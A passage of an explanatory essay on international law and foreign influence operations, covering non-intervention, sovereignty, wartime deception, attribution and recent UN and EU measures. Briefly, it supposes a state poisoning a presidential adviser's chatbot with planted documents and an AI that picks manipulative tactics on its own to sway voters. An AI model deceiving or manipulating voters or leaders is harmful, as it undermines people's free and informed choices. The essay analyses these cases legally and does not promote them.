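Two governments could judge the same operation differently. Austria considers it unlawful for a state to spread false stories about corruption in another government until that government resigns. Czechia does not treat propaganda as unlawful unless it breaks a specific rule, such as the ban on inciting genocide, so it might consider the same campaign lawful.

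States also disagree about whether a failed intervention is unlawful. The African Union holds that it is. Romania requires a causal link between the coercion and an effect on the victim's affairs. That link would be hard to prove for most campaigns, since researchers have rarely been able to show that foreign messages changed a result.

Most governments have not published their own position on how international law applies in cyberspace. Khotcholava counts only 37 that have (*The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, 2026). In July 2026 the EU put the number at over 100, but it included joint positions such as the African Union's (United Nations, *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

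More than 100 international lawyers have signed ELAC's *The Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace*, which deals with information operations. It calls on states to avoid operations that would violate sovereignty or non-intervention, but doesn't specify which operations would.

### Other possible grounds

A victim might instead claim a breach of sovereignty, which does not require coercion. In its position on the UN's Cyber Policy Portal, the Dutch government endorses a Tallinn Manual test of whether an operation infringed a state's territorial integrity and interfered with its governmental functions. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. Even the states that accept the rule have not agreed on a threshold for subtle operations, as CCDCOE's *Scenario 01* points out.

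The right of peoples to self-determination may fit election interference better. The American lawyer Jens David Ohlin has argued that foreigners who pose as citizens violate this right by secretly joining a decision that belongs to the people. His reading would cover the accounts that posed as Americans in 2016, without proof of coercion. But states have mostly applied the right to colonies and occupied territories, and few have adopted Ohlin's reading.

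Under the principle of due diligence, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. South Africa and the African Union apply this principle to digital operations. On their view, a government would have to act against a private influence company once it knew what the company was doing. Some states regard due diligence in cyberspace as only a voluntary norm. The principle also does not resolve the dispute over coercion, because it applies only if the company's conduct is of a kind that violates the victim state's rights.

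Article 20 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to ban "any propaganda for war". The UN committee that monitors the covenant applies this to propaganda that threatens or leads to aggression. Several Western states, including the United States and Britain, have entered reservations to the article. It does little to restrain a state that wants to win without fighting, because such a state is more likely to campaign for peace, as the Soviet Union did against the neutron bomb and NATO's missiles.

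The covenant also protects freedom of thought and the right to hold opinions without interference. In 1996 the same committee wrote that voters should be able to form opinions free of "manipulative interference of any kind". That phrase describes AI manipulation better than anything in the law of intervention. However, the covenant covers people within a state's territory and jurisdiction, and an attacker can argue that foreign voters are outside both. Britain made a similar argument after its agencies intercepted the communications of people living abroad, but the European Court of Human Rights rejected it in 2023 because the interception took place in Britain. A voter could apply the court's reasoning to an AI that a state runs from its own territory, but Russia has left that court's system, and China and the United States were never in it.

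The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 sets a stricter rule for embassy staff, who must not interfere in the host country's internal affairs, whether or not they use coercion. The usual penalty is expulsion.

### Lying to an enemy in war

The law on deception is clearer in armed conflict. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions permits ruses, including camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. This rule would have allowed Operation Fortitude, and it would allow a state to use AI to write false reports for an enemy president to read. A state may therefore be freer to deceive a foreign leader during a war than before one.

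International law forbids perfidy, which means gaining an enemy's trust by falsely claiming protection under the laws of war, in order to kill, injure or capture them. Pretending to surrender is the standard example. Using AI to imitate an enemy general's voice and order a retreat would probably be a lawful ruse. Using it to announce a false ceasefire so that soldiers left their trenches and could be shot would probably be perfidy.

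International law also forbids information operations that encourage war crimes. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that the United States had encouraged breaches of humanitarian law by giving the contras a manual on psychological operations.

### Four cases

The table applies these rules in peacetime to four operations, two of them in several versions.

| Operation | Likely legal status |
|---|---|
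| Altering vote counts | Clearly unlawful |
| Stealing and publishing a candidate's emails | Disputed |
| Millions of undisclosed AI conversations: false voting dates or places | Probably unlawful |
| The same: false claims about candidates | Disputed |
| The same: accurate arguments | Probably lawful |
| Hacking the chatbot of a president's adviser | Disputed, but probably a breach of sovereignty |
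| Planting misleading documents for that chatbot to find | Disputed, but probably lawful |

Altering vote counts replaces the voters' decision with the attacker's. Australia, Britain, Israel, Norway and the United States describe tampering with election results as unlawful intervention, and so do Iran's armed forces.

Hack-and-leak operations are harder to classify because international law has no general ban on spying and authentic emails give voters true information. Norway is unusual in naming such operations as a violation. In November 2016, a month after WikiLeaks began releasing the Clinton campaign's emails, the US State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, called manipulating another country's election results a clear violation, but his example did not cover leaked documents. Adding forgeries to a leak would strengthen the victim's case, at least under Costa Rica's position.

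Whether AI conversations with voters are lawful depends on their content. Telling people the wrong election day can cost them their vote, and New Zealand and Germany both treat this as possible intervention if it affects a large part of the electorate. False claims about a candidate may be unlawful in Costa Rica's view but lawful propaganda in Czechia's. Accurate arguments, even from an AI that hid who was running it, would be unlawful only under a very broad rule like Iran's. The laboratory results suggest that an attacker would lose little by using only accurate arguments.

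No published position addresses the adviser's chatbot. The president's decision clearly falls in the protected domain, but a president who follows bad advice is acting voluntarily, and Denmark expressly distinguishes influencing a state's voluntary actions from compelling them. On the wider British test, the victim could argue that it had lost control of its own foreign policy. Costa Rica's position would help the victim too, because it protects a state's capacity to make "free and informed choices". If the attacker broke into the chatbot, the victim could also claim interference with a governmental function, but planting documents on public websites involves no break-in.

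### Attribution, countermeasures and courts

Non-intervention binds only states, so a victim has to connect the operation to a government. A government is responsible for its own agencies and for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The Court set a high standard for control in the Nicaragua case, where it found that the United States had financed and trained the contras but did not hold it responsible for everything they did. A state that gave money and an AI model to a private company might likewise avoid responsibility for what the AI told voters. At the UN in July 2026, states complained that others were using such proxies so they could deny involvement, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026).

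Some interference involves no government. Florian Bayer imagines a foreign billionaire who finances an extremist party and spreads disinformation in its favour on his own social media platform. He does not breach the principle of non-intervention unless a state is behind him.

An agency that runs an AI itself can hardly avoid responsibility by blaming the software. But Germany and New Zealand require an intention to intervene or coerce, which would be hard to prove if the AI chose manipulative tactics that no official had ordered. New Zealand allows intention to be inferred from an operation's effects.

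Whether an operation is unlawful affects how the victim may respond. A state can always take unfriendly but lawful steps, such as expelling diplomats. If another state has broken international law, the victim may also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as disabling the servers that run the operation. Countermeasures must be proportionate, avoid force and stop when the violation ends. A victim that takes countermeasures against the wrong state, or in response to a lawful operation, breaks the law itself.

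No international court has ruled on whether deceiving voters or leaders is coercion. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain generally accepts the Court's jurisdiction. The United States withdrew its acceptance during the Nicaragua case and in 1986 vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the judgment. Victims may also be unwilling to reveal secret intelligence in court. Many governments run their own influence operations and may prefer vague rules. The UN General Assembly could ask the Court for an advisory opinion without those states' consent, but has not done so on this question.

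### Recent developments

In 2025, a UN working group that had discussed the security of digital technology since 2021 agreed to create a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism held its first substantive session in New York on 20–24 July 2026. A group of 33 states asked it to discuss sovereignty and intervention, among other subjects. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026) explains that the Mechanism decides by consensus, so any state can block a decision, and that states still disagree about whether new binding rules are necessary.

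Russia pressed for binding agreements at the July session, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Western governments have long suspected that a treaty against hostile information would help authoritarian states justify censorship. The Pacific Islands Forum warned against rushing into new obligations before smaller states have had the chance to work out what existing law requires. China called for updated rules and for every country's right to choose its AI technology freely, in a position paper its Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced during the session. Delegates named disinformation among the main threats, but the Mechanism's first working groups, due to meet on 7–11 December 2026, will focus on protecting critical infrastructure.

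The EU has acted without waiting for agreement at the UN. In October 2024 it created a sanctions programme for Russia's hybrid activities, which include sabotage, cyberattacks and information manipulation. The programme lets the EU freeze people's assets and ban them from entry without first proving that Russia broke international law. In December 2025 the EU sanctioned John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, whom it accused of running fake news sites and supporting Storm-1516, the group behind the Talarico video. The sanctions did not stop Storm-1516, which released that video ten months later.

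The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this changes what they decide and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It is unclear whether getting someone to vote differently counts as significant harm. The Act also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European army could build a manipulative system to use against a foreign public without breaching the Act. Companies that want to keep selling AI in Europe have to comply with the Act, though a hostile state would probably ignore it.
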